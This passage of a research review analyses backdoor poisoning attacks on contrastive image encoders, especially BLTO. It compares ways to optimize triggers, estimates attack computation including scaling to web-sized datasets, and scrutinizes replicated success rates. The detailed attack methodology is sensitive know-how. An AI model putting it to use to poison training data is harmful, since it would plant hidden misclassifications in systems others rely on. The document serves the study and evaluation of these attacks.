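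### Full retraining

The survey *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (2025) describes the most literal form of bi-level poisoning, in which the outer step updates the poisoned data after the inner optimization reaches a local minimum. This makes θ accurate but doesn't supply dθ*/dψ. In the scalar example, alternation stopped at ψ = 1 even though θ was exact throughout.

An attacker could estimate the derivative by training twice, with slightly different triggers, and comparing the results. But a generator has many weights, and each would need its own comparison. Random differences between two runs might also be larger than the effect of a tiny change in the trigger. Early attacks avoided this difficulty by targeting simple models. According to *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (2020), another survey, they required the attacker to solve the inner problem exactly, which is possible with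 support vector machines, a classical kind of classifier.

### Unrolling a few training steps

*MetaPoison* estimates the indirect term by simulating a short stretch of training and differentiating through it. With two steps of size α, the program computes

θ₁ = θ₀ − α ∇_θ L(ψ, θ₀)

θ₂ = θ₁ − α ∇_θ L(ψ, θ₁)

and then the gradient of F at θ₂ with respect to ψ, the poison. Backpropagation runs from the outer loss through both updates to the poisoned images, because each update used them. The starting weights θ₀ count as a constant, so the calculation leaves out whatever the poison did to training before that point.

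In the scalar example, K unrolled steps give dθ/dψ = 0.5 · (1 − (1 − α)^K) in place of the exact 0.5. For α = 0.5, and with θ trained to the end between updates, the search settles at these points:

| Steps unrolled | Estimate of dθ*/dψ | ψ | Loss F |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (alternation) | 0 | 1.00 | 1.125 |
| 1 | 0.25 | 1.33 | 0.944 |
| 2 | 0.375 | 1.47 | 0.910 |
| Unlimited (exact) | 0.5 | 1.60 | 0.900 |

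Two steps remove most of the gap. But with a step size of α = 0.01, two steps would recover only 2% of the indirect term, and the search would stop at ψ = 1.01. The share of the indirect term that a short simulation recovers depends on the step size and the curvature of the training loss.

*MetaPoison* uses two steps in all its experiments, whereas an earlier attack on deep networks used 60 to 200, and unrolling a complete training run would take about 100,000. The paper justifies the small number partly by citing other researchers' proof that, under mild conditions, the error shrinks exponentially as K grows. In the example, the error also shrinks exponentially, as (1 − α)^K, but slowly when α is small. The resulting underestimate would be a bigger problem for BLTO than for a pure-response attack. A pure-response attack has only the indirect term, so the attacker can still use an estimate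 that is far too small to decide how to change the poison, as long as it points in the right direction. In BLTO the two terms would be added together, so if the indirect term were underestimated, the direct term would dominate.

The paper also defends the approximation by arguing that accuracy is not the goal. *MetaPoison* reports that poison crafted on a single surrogate overfits to that network's weights at that stage of training. An exact gradient for one random run would worsen this overfitting, and keeping K small helps limit it.

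BLTO and *MetaPoison* simplify the inner problem in nearly opposite ways. *MetaPoison* adds the poison only in the two simulated training steps, which it then discards, and trains its surrogates on clean data. Its gradient therefore includes the poison's immediate effect on training, but that effect never accumulates in the surrogates. BLTO lets the effect accumulate by training its surrogate on poisoned data over successive rounds, but its gradient omits that effect.

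### Implicit differentiation

Lorraine and colleagues work with the implicit-function formula itself and approximate the inverse Hessian by a sum, the Neumann series. With H for the Hessian, I for the identity matrix and a step size α,

H⁻¹ = α [ I + (I − αH) + (I − αH)² + … ].

In the scalar example, H = 1, and with α = 0.5 the series begins 0.5 + 0.25 + 0.125 and its sum approaches the correct value of 1. The first two terms add up to 0.75, which multiplied by 0.5 gives 0.375, the same estimate as two unrolled steps. Lorraine and colleagues show that unrolling i steps around fully trained weights is equivalent to using the first i terms of the series. Unlike unrolling, the series needs only the final weights, not a record of the steps that led to them. The program also never writes out the Hessian, since it can compute the product of H and a vector directly.

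In a demonstration similar to BLTO's setting, they trained a network to alter training images so that a classifier trained on the altered images would do well on validation data, treating each of the network's weights as a hyperparameter. With an attacker's loss in place of the validation loss, that network would be a trigger generator. The indirect term can therefore feasibly be approximated for such a generator, at least when the inner problem is ordinary supervised training.

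SimSiam, which BLTO uses for the inner problem, fits the formula badly. The encoder that minimizes the SimSiam loss is a collapsed one that gives every image the same vector, so the attacker's similarity would be perfect for any trigger. θ therefore has to be the useful encoder that training reaches in practice. Because of the stop-gradient, SimSiam's updates do not follow the full gradient of its loss, so one would have to apply the theorem to the update rule, with the derivative of the update in place of the Hessian. That matrix also has no inverse if some change of weights leaves the updates at zero, and SimSiam permits such changes. For instance, doubling the last layer of the predictor doubles its output vectors, but the loss ignores their length. An approximation could work around this, but the exact formula does not apply.

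### Gradient matching

A third way to estimate the indirect term follows from looking a single step ahead. If the victim takes one small training step, the attacker's loss becomes approximately

F(θ − α ∇_θ L) ≈ F(θ) − α (∇_θ F · ∇_θ L).

In a pure-response attack, the poison affects only ∇_θ L, the gradient of the victim's training loss. To lower its own loss F, the attacker should therefore choose poisoned images whose training gradient points in the same direction as the gradient of F. The steps the victim takes to reduce L then also reduce F.

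Geiping, Fowl and colleagues (2020), in *Witches' Brew*, turned this into an attack. They minimize

1 − cos( ∇_θ F, ∇_θ L_p ),

where L_p is the training loss on the poisoned images alone and cos is the cosine of the angle between the two gradients. Ideally the two gradients would match at every set of weights that the victim passes through. Gradients change so much in size during training that this is not feasible, so the attack compares only their directions, and it does so at one set of weights, those of a network trained on clean data. That network never changes while the attacker optimizes the poison.

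This approximates the inner problem more crudely than unrolling does, but Geiping and colleagues report that it succeeds more often than *MetaPoison*. They changed 0.1% of the training images, shifting each color value by at most 8, and made a ResNet-34 trained from scratch on ImageNet misclassify a chosen picture. The scalar example is therefore limited evidence about attack strength, since approximating the hypergradient more closely does not necessarily make an attack stronger.

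The weakness of this approach is that it uses a clean network, while a real victim trains on the poison and passes through different weights. In *Sleeper Agent*, Souri and colleagues use the same matching objective but periodically retrain the surrogate on the current poisoned data. In their baseline experiments they retrained it four times, about every 50 steps of a usual 250. They explain that the changes may otherwise overfit to a clean network, and report that retraining often raised the attack's success by more than 20%. *Sleeper Agent* thus combines an estimate of the indirect term with alternation, while BLTO relies on alternation alone.

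| Approach | How the poison's effect on training enters | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Full retraining | The surrogate finishes training on each version of the poison | The derivative, unless the attacker compares many runs |
| Unrolling (*MetaPoison*) | The gradient passes back through two simulated steps | The poison's effect on training before and after those steps |
| Implicit differentiation (Lorraine and colleagues) | A formula gives the shift in the end point of training | The path of training and all other end points |
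| Gradient matching (Geiping and colleagues) | The poison's training gradient points the same way as the attacker's | Weights other than those of one clean network |
| Gradient matching with retraining (Souri and colleagues) | The same, at weights that the poison has already changed | Weights between one retraining and the next |
| Alternation (Sun and colleagues) | The surrogate trains on the poison between updates | The entire indirect term |

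### Alternation in two related attacks

Among attacks on labeled data, the most similar to BLTO is *COMBAT* (Huynh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024), published the same year. *COMBAT* trains a trigger generator together with a surrogate classifier and leaves all labels correct. For each small batch of images, it puts the trigger on some images of the target class, updates the classifier once on the batch, and then updates the generator once so that the classifier assigns triggered images to the target class. Because the classifier's weights stay fixed during the generator's update, *COMBAT* drops the indirect term, as BLTO does. Unlike BLTO, it alternates between the classifier and the generator after every single update.

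Huynh and colleagues compared alternating updates of the surrogate and the generator with a simpler procedure, training the generator against a fixed classifier that had seen only clean data. On CIFAR-10, alternating did clearly better across the trigger strengths they tried. So training the surrogate on poisoned data between generator updates helps, even when the generator's gradient omits the poison's effect on the surrogate.

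"Bi-Level Trigger Optimization Against Contrastive Image Encoders" also reports that, with only the attack loss and a penalty on trigger size, the generator learned perturbations that fool a classifier whether or not its training data was poisoned. On CIFAR-10, the attack success rate was 94.7% when the victim had trained on data with 5% poisoned images and 91.3% when it had trained on clean data, so poisoning added only 3.4 percentage points. This is expected from the direct term, which rewards any change to an image that shifts the current classifier's output but doesn't reward making the training data more harmful.

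They fixed this by adding a clean classifier to the generator's loss and requiring that the classifier still label triggered images correctly. This keeps the generator from relying on the weaknesses of clean networks, so it has to rely on the backdoor. The success rate rose slightly to 97.7% on the poisoned victim and fell to 6.6% on the clean one.

BLTO's loss has no such term, so part of its trigger's effect could come from ordinary adversarial perturbation. Sun and colleagues list success rates at chance level for encoders without a backdoor, but don't specify which trigger, if any, the test images carried. The direct check would be to apply the finished generator to images and pass them through an encoder trained on clean data. The source of the effect matters to a defender because, as Huynh and colleagues point out, standard defenses against adversarial perturbations can reduce the adversarial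 part of the effect.

*Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks on Unsupervised Contrastive Learning* (He, Zha and Katabi, 2022) proposes the other related attack, contrastive poisoning, which has no target category and makes the encoder worse overall. It also alternates between training an encoder and updating the poison. Test images carry no trigger, so the poison affects accuracy on them only through the trained encoder. The poison updates therefore need a loss computed on the poisoned images, such as the contrastive loss.

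In the poisoning attack by He and colleagues, both views of a poisoned image contain the perturbation, and each view goes through a different branch of the network. Ordinary training with SimSiam or BYOL sends the gradient through only one branch at a time, which would miss how the perturbation changes the other view, so He and colleagues send gradients through both. BLTO's outer step avoids this problem because only one of the two images in each comparison carries the trigger, and the reference image doesn't depend on the generator. He and colleagues report a drastic loss of performance, though a smaller one for methods with a momentum encoder, the slowly updated copy that BYOL and MoCo use.

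### Warm and cold starts

Every method that trains a surrogate repeatedly must also choose the starting weights for each run. A cold start reinitializes the weights each time the trigger changes. A warm start continues from the previous round's weights, which takes less compute because small changes to the trigger should require only small corrections. Vicol, Lorraine and colleagues (2022) showed in *On Implicit Bias in Overparameterized Bilevel Optimization* that cold and warm starts can lead to different solutions when the inner or outer problem has more parameters than it needs.

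An invented example shows why. Suppose an encoder has two weights, θ₁ and θ₂, both initially 0. Training on images with a first trigger changes only θ₁, moving it to 1, and training on images with a second trigger changes only θ₂, also moving it to 1. A warm-started surrogate that trains on the first set and then the second goes from (0, 0) to (1, 0) to (1, 1). A victim that trains from scratch on the second set ends at (0, 1). Both solve the second training problem perfectly, but the surrogate still has θ₁ = 1 from the first. If the generator depends on that value, it will work on the surrogate and fail on the victim.

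Vicol and colleagues found that warm-started inner solutions can contain a surprising amount of information about the outer objective, even when there are few outer parameters. *Test like you Train in Implicit Deep Learning* (2023) summarizes their conclusion as overfitting and information leakage, and mentions that they tested a network that learns data augmentations. BLTO has a similar structure, but its inner training has no labels, so these results don't establish the same effect there. If it occurs, the surrogate's training history could make the trigger look more effective than it is.

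BLTO mixes warm and cold starts. It warm-starts the surrogate from round to round but occasionally restarts it to remove the influence of old triggers. Sun and colleagues say only that the restarts happen "regularly", so their frequency is unclear. A strict cold start would train each new surrogate to completion before updating the generator.

The generator also retains what it learned from an earlier surrogate after a restart, until later updates replace it. In *MetaPoison*, 24 surrogates cover many stages of training in every update. BLTO has only one surrogate at a time, so its final generator may be somewhat better suited to the training stage at which the search ends than to other stages.

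### Attacks that avoid the inner problem

Liu, Jia and Gong (2022) gave three reasons for not optimizing the bi-level problem in *PoisonedEncoder*: the attacker lacks the victim's clean data, doesn't know the victim's contrastive loss, and faces a highly nonlinear encoder. BLTO guesses at the first two, using its own clean set for the data and SimSiam for the loss, and handles the nonlinearity by dropping the indirect term.

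PoisonedEncoder uses a different approximate solution, which is to paste a selected picture next to a reference image. When random crops pair the two, contrastive training raises their similarity, so the victim's training gradient for that pair of views already points in the direction the attacker wants. PoisonedEncoder's pasting rule directly constructs images with this property, which gradient matching has to search for.

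More recent work has mostly continued with this approach. Dai and colleagues describe Noisy Alignment, the 2025 attack with composite images, as also optimizing the layout of the image. They re-tested six attacks in 2026 and describe only BLTO as using bi-level optimization.

*Hidden Backdoor Attack on Deep Contrastive Clustering* (Zhou, Zhuo and colleagues, October 2026) extends backdoors to deep contrastive clustering, in which a network sorts unlabeled images into groups as it learns. The paper allows for an attacker who trains a surrogate, but its attack never uses one and draws its triggers from a manually designed collection. In the experiments, each trigger began as a random 4 × 4 grid of colors, which was enlarged to a patch and pasted at a random position.

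Their results suggest that a search might be worthwhile. On ImageNet-10, a set of ten ImageNet categories, they poisoned 10% of the images and measured how accurately the network grouped images with the trigger. Accuracy was 73.2%, 77.9% and 83.1% with three hand-made patterns, compared with 89.3% for the clean model, so chance differences between patterns changed the damage considerably. Size also mattered. In a separate test, patches of 50 × 50 pixels did more harm than patches of 40 × 40 or 60 × 60. Zhou and colleagues list learned triggers among the open questions.

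## How much computation does it need?

With modest settings, BLTO should take less computation than training one victim encoder. This is an estimate, because Sun and colleagues report no GPU time. They also give no values for the number of rounds N, the surrogate steps per round K or the generator steps per round J, though their released code presumably sets all three. Even without those values, one can count the work in each part of a round and see which parts take the most computation.

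### The work in one round

Let F be the computation needed to pass one image forward through the surrogate encoder, and G the same for the generator. As a rule of thumb, the backward pass through a network takes about twice as much computation as the forward pass. Half of that computes the gradients of the weights, and the other half carries the gradient back to earlier layers.

A surrogate step runs the encoder forward and backward on two views of each of the B images in a batch. The computation is 2B × 3F = 6BF, ignoring SimSiam's small predictor.

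A generator step uses both networks. The program passes B clean images forward through the generator, then passes the triggered views and (assuming equal numbers) B reference views forward through the encoder. In the backward pass, the gradient goes through the encoder only for the triggered views, since the reference views don't depend on the generator. The encoder is frozen, so the program can skip its weight gradients. The encoder therefore takes 3BF, and the generator's full forward and backward pass adds 3BG.

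Each round also starts with one forward pass of the generator over the R reference images. Together,

C ≈ N [ RG + 6KBF + 3JB(F + G) ].

The generator has to output a complete image, so G is not necessarily small compared with F. If the two are equal, a generator step takes as much computation as a surrogate step.

### Step counts for CIFAR-10

Sun and colleagues give the attacker's batch size as 512. With 50,000 images, one epoch (a full pass through the data) takes 98 steps, the last on a partial batch. In the experiment where they tracked the attack during training, the victim trained for 800 epochs, or 78,400 steps at this batch size.

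Suppose the search takes N = 1,000 rounds. This number and the values of K below are illustrative.

| Surrogate steps per round, K | Total surrogate steps | Equivalent in 800-epoch victim runs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 0.01 |
| 10 | 10,000 | 0.13 |
| 98 (one epoch) | 98,000 | 1.25 |
| 78,400 (full retraining) | 78.4 million | 1,000 |

For K = J = 10 and G = F, the formula gives about 62 million forward passes, with backward passes converted to their equivalent in forward passes. A victim training run takes about 240 million, so the search needs roughly a quarter as much computation. If the victim's training took a day, the search would take about six hours on the same machine.

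Related work often uses a small K, but on easier problems. *COMBAT* uses one surrogate step per round, as does *Rethinking Graph Backdoor Attacks* (2024), which attacks networks that classify linked items such as papers and their citations. But both surrogates learn from labels, and the graph attack's has only two layers.

The saving limits how long the surrogate trains. At K = 10, it sees about 5,000 images per round, of which about 51 carry the trigger. Over the whole search it trains for the equivalent of 102 epochs, and for less than that between restarts, while a victim may train for 800. This could matter because some backdoors fade late in training. *Backdooring Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning by Noisy Alignment* (Chen, Gui and colleagues, 2025) reports this pattern for CorruptEncoder, an attack that arranges objects and triggers on background images. Its success rate reached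 60–80% within the first 50 to 100 epochs and then often declined. An attacker who wanted the trigger to survive later training would need a larger K or fewer restarts.

Leaving out the inner loop altogether would save every surrogate step, but Sun and colleagues found that the attack then became much less reliable.

### What has to fit in memory

ResNet-18, the surrogate for CIFAR-10, has about 11 million weights, which take up 44 MB at four bytes each. The gradients and the optimizer's running averages bring the total to perhaps 130 MB. The 50,000 images need another 154 MB at one byte per color value.

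The activations, the intermediate results kept for the backward pass, take far more memory. Versions of ResNet-18 for small images usually have 64 channels at the full 32 × 32 resolution in their first layers. One such layer produces 65,536 numbers per view, or 268 MB for the 1,024 views of a surrogate step. That is more than the weights, gradients and running averages combined, and the network has many layers.

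A generator step needs the activations of both networks for B images, but none for the reference views. Since the two kinds of step never run at the same time, the larger one determines the peak:

memory ≈ weights and optimizer data of both networks + B × max(2a, a + b),

where a and b are the activation memory per image in the encoder and the generator. A smaller batch reduces the second term in proportion.

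SimSiam needs relatively few resources as a surrogate. BYOL and MoCo v2 must also store a second copy of the encoder, and MoCo v2 must store a queue of vectors as well. Dai and colleagues point out that SimCLR relies on large batches for its comparisons. Sun and colleagues also tried BYOL and SimCLR as surrogates on CIFAR-10, and neither did better than SimSiam overall.

### The price of a fuller gradient

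Unrolling and implicit differentiation would add the indirect term that alternation omits, but both need Hessian-vector products, each of which takes about as long as two ordinary gradient computations. The estimates below use that ratio and measure work in surrogate steps.

| Method | Extra work per generator step | Extra memory |
|---|---|---|
| Alternation | None | None |
| Unrolling two training steps | About 6 surrogate steps | Activations and weights of both steps |
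| Implicit differentiation with 20 terms | About 40 surrogate steps | A few vectors as long as the list of weights |

In the illustrative search, the surrogate and generator steps together take as much computation as 20,000 surrogate steps. Unrolling two steps for each of the 10,000 generator updates would raise this to 80,000, about one victim run. Implicit differentiation would raise it to 420,000, more than five victim runs. It would probably also need a larger K, since its formula assumes that the surrogate has finished training.

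A fuller gradient would make the search take perhaps 4 to 20 times as much computation, which a well-equipped attacker could manage. Retraining the surrogate fully in every round would take thousands of times as much computation as the illustrative search. Unrolling a complete run would require too much memory. Even if the program kept only the weights after each of the 78,400 steps and recomputed everything else, it would have to store about 3.4 terabytes for a single generator update.

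Other researchers also drop the indirect term to save computation. *Unnoticeable Backdoor Attacks on Graph Neural Networks* (2023) reports that solving the inner problem in every round takes a lot of computation, and instead uses a limited number of surrogate steps followed by a first-order generator update. *HeteroHBA* (2025) and *Poisoning the Inner Prediction Logic of Graph Neural Networks* (2026) use the same scheme.

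### Reported running times

The available timings for comparable attacks come from other kinds of models or search, so they give only a rough idea of how much computation BLTO would need.

*LADDER* (2024) is the closest comparison in terms of data. It searches for a trigger on CIFAR-10 with an evolutionary algorithm, which repeatedly varies a population of candidate triggers and keeps the better ones. The search took 370 seconds on average over five runs with a ResNet-18 surrogate. It took 1,100 seconds with GoogleNet, which had the fewest parameters of the five surrogates tested, so parameter count is a poor guide to F, the computation in a forward pass. *LADDER* also lacks BLTO's contrastive inner loop, which could account for half of BLTO's computation or more.

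*Rethinking Graph Backdoor Attacks* uses a bi-level search much like BLTO's. On a graph of research papers, its attack took about 20 seconds longer to train than two earlier attacks, on one Nvidia A6000 GPU with 48 GB of memory. Its networks are small, so this difference is a poor predictor of training time on images.

*BadTime* (2025) attacks models that forecast time series, such as electricity use. On one Nvidia H100, an epoch on data with 321 variables took less than seven minutes and less than 5 GB of GPU memory. Most of the time the attack added went into optimizing the trigger. The attacker trains the victim's model, so the total time includes training that a data poisoner would leave to the victim.

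*Simpler, Faster, Stronger* (2021) estimated the cost of large-scale contrastive training from published training times and cloud prices. Its estimate for the largest SimCLR model was 15 hours on 128 cores of Google's TPU v3 chips, or about $1,720. Repeating that run for each of 1,000 rounds would cost $1.7 million and take 625 days on the same hardware. An attacker whose whole search used as much computation as one run would pay about $1,720 at those prices, before storage and failed attempts.

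### Training the generator once and applying it

An attacker runs the search once per generator. Adding the trigger to an image then takes one forward pass, whether the image goes into the training data or into the finished system. Adding it to the 500 trucks on CIFAR-10 takes less than a hundred-thousandth of the computation of the illustrative search. The attacker can use the same generator against every victim who collects the poisoned images, but a new target category requires a new search because the reference images define the goal.

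Fixed triggers need no search. An ordinary processor can quickly paste SSL-Backdoor's patch or add the waves that Li and colleagues chose for CTRL.

Noisy Alignment uses a geometric calculation instead of a search. Chen and colleagues place a reference image next to a "shadow" image, an ordinary picture of any category with the trigger pasted onto its center. They calculate which layout gives two random crops the best chance of capturing one image each, with the whole trigger included. In the best side-by-side layout, the two images touch and fill a canvas twice as wide as it is high, because any gap or margin would make a successful pair of crops less likely. This result holds for images of any size, so the attacker only has to pick one of four directions at random and paste the images together. For ImageNet-100, Chen and colleagues made about 650 such composites without training any network.

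To find out whether the poison works, an attacker needs at least one trial run of contrastive training, whichever method produced the trigger. Under the assumptions above, a full trial run takes about four times as much computation as BLTO's search, so a fixed trigger loses much of its computational advantage if the attacker tests the poison.

### Scaling to web data

The formula for the attacker's computation does not include the number of images in the victim's dataset. One epoch on a billion images, the number used to train SEER, would take the victim about 2 million steps at a batch size of 512, but the attacker could still run 10,000 surrogate steps on a small sample. The computation needed for the search then depends on how closely the surrogate has to imitate the victim.

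Larger images make every step take more computation. A 224 × 224 image has 49 times as many pixels as a CIFAR-10 image, and the work in a convolutional layer grows roughly in proportion. Networks for large images usually shrink them in the first layers, which offsets part of the increase. The attacker doesn't necessarily have to use the same type of encoder as the victim. Sun and colleagues trained their generator against a ResNet-34 and then attacked a small vision transformer, which is a different type of network.

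The poisoning rate may matter more. At 1%, a batch of 512 contains about five triggered images. Chen and colleagues cite an earlier attack on contrastive learning that needed to corrupt as few as one image in a million. At that rate, a surrogate trained on the victim's mixture would see a triggered image about once every 2,000 steps. If each round needed one such image, 1,000 rounds would take about 2 million steps, 200 times as many as in the illustrative search.

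An attacker would avoid this by raising the poisoning rate in the surrogate's data. That keeps the amount of computation low, but the trigger then adapts to an encoder whose training data contains it thousands of times more often than the victim's will. Sun and colleagues tested victims whose data came mostly from a different dataset, but they kept the poisoning rate at 1%, so their results don't show whether this shortcut would work.

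At the same 1% rate, an attacker would have to poison 10 million images in a dataset of a billion. If a forward pass took as much compute as on CIFAR-10, applying the generator to those images would add about a sixth to the compute for the illustrative search. Finding 10 million pictures of the target category would probably be harder than running the generator on them.

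## How often does the attack succeed?

In Sun and colleagues' main experiment, BLTO's attack success rate (ASR) ranged from 84.63% to 99.82%, and it beat both fixed triggers in every setting. Two later studies re-tested the attack, and both found high rates on CIFAR-10 and lower ones on ImageNet-100. One also found that on CIFAR-10 the trigger usually works even on unpoisoned encoders.

### The main experiment

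Sun and colleagues trained one generator per dataset against a SimSiam surrogate, with trucks, apples and nautiluses as the target categories. They put the trigger on 1% of the training images and then trained victim encoders with SimCLR, BYOL and SimSiam. Surrogate and victim used the same network, a ResNet-18 for the two CIFAR datasets and a ResNet-34 for ImageNet-100. They classified each test image by a vote among the clean, labeled training images with the most similar features.

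| Dataset | Victim | ASR, SSL-Backdoor | ASR, CTRL | ASR, BLTO | Clean accuracy without poison | Clean accuracy with BLTO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SimCLR | 20.81% | 32.18% | 91.27% | 90.36% | 90.10% |
| CIFAR-10 | BYOL | 17.04% | 23.88% | 94.78% | 91.53% | 91.21% |
| CIFAR-10 | SimSiam | 12.89% | 34.76% | 84.63% | 91.24% | 90.18% |
| CIFAR-100 | SimCLR | 33.61% | 53.49% | 90.38% | 61.12% | 61.09% |
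| CIFAR-100 | BYOL | 41.58% | 85.67% | 92.13% | 62.31% | 62.15% |
| CIFAR-100 | SimSiam | 10.17% | 64.98% | 86.21% | 62.46% | 62.69% |
| ImageNet-100 | SimCLR | 6.20% | 46.58% | 96.45% | 71.57% | 71.33% |
| ImageNet-100 | BYOL | 13.86% | 43.16% | 99.82% | 77.92% | 77.68% |
| ImageNet-100 | SimSiam | 13.10% | 35.62% | 98.58% | 74.13% | 74.01% |

The largest drop in victim accuracy under BLTO was 1.1 percentage points, for SimSiam on CIFAR-10. BLTO's attack success rate was higher than that of CTRL, the better of the two fixed triggers, by between 6 points (BYOL on CIFAR-100) and 71 points (BYOL on CIFAR-10). SimSiam victims were the hardest to attack on both CIFAR datasets, even though the surrogate also used SimSiam.

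If the CIFAR-10 rates include the 1,000 real trucks among the 10,000 test images, and the classifier gets all of those right, an ASR of 84.63% means it mistook 82.9% of the other images for trucks. The correction matters more for weak attacks such as SSL-Backdoor on SimSiam, whose rate would fall from 12.89% to 3.2%.

With 10,000 test images, the choice of images shifts a success rate near 90% by only about 0.3 points. Retraining the victim could shift it more, and Sun and colleagues report only one number per setting. Their BYOL result on CIFAR-10 is 94.78% in the main comparison but 97.17% in a later one that appears to use the same setup. They also tested only one target category per dataset. The pasted patch worked far better for some categories than for others, so BLTO's rates for other categories could be quite different.

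### The re-test of 2026

Dai and colleagues ran six attacks under the same protocol in May 2026. On CIFAR-10 they again chose trucks as the target and poisoned 1% of the images. They trained a ResNet-18 for 600 epochs with each of the three methods above and with MoCo v2. They then repeated the test on ImageNet-100 with the four attacks that had worked at least partly.

| Attack | ASR on CIFAR-10 | ASR on ImageNet-100 |
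|---|---|---|
| SSL-Backdoor | 13% (MoCo v2) to 39% (BYOL) | Near chance |
| PoisonedEncoder | About 10%, which is chance | Not tested |
| CorruptEncoder | About 10%, which is chance | Not tested |
| CTRL | 97.9% (SimCLR), 93.2% (SimSiam), 66% (BYOL), 10% (MoCo v2) | Near chance |
| BLTO | 90.8% (SimCLR) to 92.8% (BYOL) | About 10 points lower than on CIFAR-10 |
| Noisy Alignment | Above 88% on all four, nearly 100% on SimCLR and BYOL | Nearly 100% on three, about 85% on MoCo v2 |

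BLTO's results on CIFAR-10 replicated well. Another group trained its own victim models, included a method missing from the original main comparison, and got success rates within a few points of the originals. The success rate leveled off after about 500 epochs.

Some of the failures depend on the experimental setup. Dai and colleagues explain that PoisonedEncoder and CorruptEncoder rely on the target category being absent from the unlabeled data, but here the data contained thousands of clean truck images. SSL-Backdoor probably did badly on ImageNet-100 because the patch stayed the same size while the images got larger. Chen and colleagues enlarged the patch to 50 × 50 pixels and measured success rates of 34% to 70% with the same attack.

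On ImageNet-100, BLTO's success rate also fluctuated considerably during training, so the result depends partly on when the victim stops training. Chen and colleagues found even lower rates on this dataset: 77.6% for BYOL, 51.0% for SimCLR, 45.1% for MoCo v2 and 31.6% for SimSiam. The SimSiam figure is 67 percentage points below the one Sun and colleagues reported.

Different poisoning rates could explain part of that gap. Chen and colleagues poisoned only 0.5% of the dataset, which leaves about half of the target category clean, whereas Sun and colleagues poisoned nearly the whole category. In a separate test on CIFAR-10, BLTO's success rate rose with the poisoning rate and with the size of the allowed perturbation.

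Chen and colleagues instead blame the victim's augmentations, which they say especially damage invisible triggers. For BLTO, this conflicts with Sun and colleagues' finding that the attack still succeeded 99.13% of the time after they added Gaussian blur to a SimSiam victim's augmentations on ImageNet-100. The victims in the 2026 test were also much weaker encoders, with clean accuracy on ImageNet-100 between 32% and 53%, compared with 71% to 78% in the original experiment. Nobody has separated the effects of these factors, so the near-perfect ImageNet-100 results of 2024 remain unconfirmed.

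### How much of the success comes from the poisoning?

Chen and colleagues tested BLTO's trigger on clean encoders as well. On CIFAR-10 the ASR was already 80% to 90%.

They therefore also list a normalized rate, which appears to be the poisoned encoder's ASR minus a clean encoder's. If so, subtracting the normalized rate from the poisoned encoder's ASR gives the clean encoder's ASR.

| Dataset | Victim | ASR, poisoned encoder | ASR, clean encoder (by subtraction) | Difference |
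|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | MoCo v2 | 99.1% | 86.0% | 13.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | BYOL | 99.4% | 90.3% | 9.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | SimSiam | 99.1% | 81.4% | 17.7 |
| CIFAR-10 | SimCLR | 98.7% | 83.1% | 15.6 |
| ImageNet-100 | MoCo v2 | 45.1% | 11.1% | 34.0 |
| ImageNet-100 | BYOL | 77.6% | 30.5% | 47.1 |
| ImageNet-100 | SimSiam | 31.6% | 8.5% | 23.1 |
| ImageNet-100 | SimCLR | 51.0% | 17.2% | 33.8 |

On CIFAR-10, BLTO's trigger acts largely as an ordinary adversarial perturbation. The small differences poisoning made there don't prove that the poison is weak, because when 86.0% of triggered images land in the target category without poisoning, it can add at most 14 points, and it added 13.1. On ImageNet-100, fewer triggered images landed in the target category without poisoning, and poisoning accounted for most of the success with every victim.

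The result also affects how to interpret the 10% baseline that Sun and colleagues list on CIFAR-10 for encoders without a backdoor. If the generator Chen and colleagues used behaves like the original, that baseline can't be for images with BLTO's trigger. It is probably for images with no trigger, which makes the poisoning look responsible for the entire rise from 10% to 91%.

The cause of an error makes no difference to somebody whose system misreads an image, but it matters for the claim that BLTO plants a backdoor. On CIFAR-10, a high ASR alone is poor evidence for that claim. Dai and colleagues' replication has the same limitation because it reports raw rates.

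### CTRL at 32% and at 98%

For CTRL on CIFAR-10 with a SimCLR victim, Sun and colleagues measured an ASR of 32.18%, while Dai and colleagues measured 97.9%, both at a poisoning rate of 1%. If the higher figure is right, CTRL beats BLTO on this victim without any optimization.

Sun and colleagues measured different success rates for the attack than Li and colleagues, who designed it, had published. They attributed the difference to how the victim trains the encoder. Their encoders reached almost 90% clean accuracy, while those of Li and colleagues reached about 80%, and they argued that real victims would prefer the more accurate encoders. The 2026 test fits this explanation, since most of its encoders were also near 80%.

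| Study | Clean accuracy | ASR of CTRL |
|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | 80.5% | 85.3% |
| Sun and colleagues | 89.8% | 32.2% |
| Chen and colleagues, with blur | 72.4% | 22.0% |
| Chen and colleagues, without blur | 69.1% | 81.1% |
| Dai and colleagues | 80.3% | 97.9% |

None of these studies tested the explanation by varying only accuracy. The indirect evidence mostly counts against it. When Chen and colleagues removed one augmentation, CTRL's success rate changed by 59 points and accuracy by 3. Their victim encoders with blur were far less accurate than those of Sun and colleagues, and CTRL did even worse on them.

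The original CTRL results and the re-test by Sun and colleagues can be compared on nine combinations of three datasets and three victims. The later encoders were more accurate in all nine. CTRL's success rate fell in six but rose in three, including from 42.3% to 85.7% for BYOL on CIFAR-100 and from 20.4% to 46.6% for SimCLR on ImageNet-100. The ImageNet-100 results are only roughly comparable because Li and colleagues shrank those images to 64 × 64 pixels. Still, the three increases don't fit a general rule that accurate encoders resist CTRL.

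Results with MoCo also conflict with the accuracy explanation, which predicts that the attack would succeed more often on the less accurate encoder. Sun and colleagues report that CTRL had a 95.54% success rate on a MoCo victim with 90.03% accuracy. In the 2026 test, CTRL stayed at chance on MoCo v2, an improved version of the method, with an accuracy of about 76%. The 95.54% figure may be unreliable, though, because the same table gives a success rate of 90.88% for an encoder with no backdoor. The table's first two success rates are also identical to two from a test of batch sizes, which is probably a copying error.

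Several other differences could have caused the gap:

- **Blur.** It weakens CTRL badly, but Sun and colleagues say that their default victim doesn't use it. It explains their result only if it was switched on by accident.
- **Trigger strength at test time.** Li and colleagues raised CTRL's success rate from 36% to 99% by making the trigger five times as strong on test images only. The 36% came from using the same strength in training and testing, and it is close to the disputed 32%. (Another of their tables gives 67.3% for what seems to be the same setting.) Sun and colleagues say that they strictly followed the official CTRL code, which would normally use the stronger trigger.
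- **Length of training.** Chen and colleagues observed that CTRL's success can decline late in training. Longer training also tends to make an encoder more accurate, so accuracy could go along with the failure without causing it.
- **SimCLR's temperature.** When Sun and colleagues varied it for BLTO, the success rate went from 10% to 82% while accuracy stayed at about 90%. CTRL might be just as sensitive.

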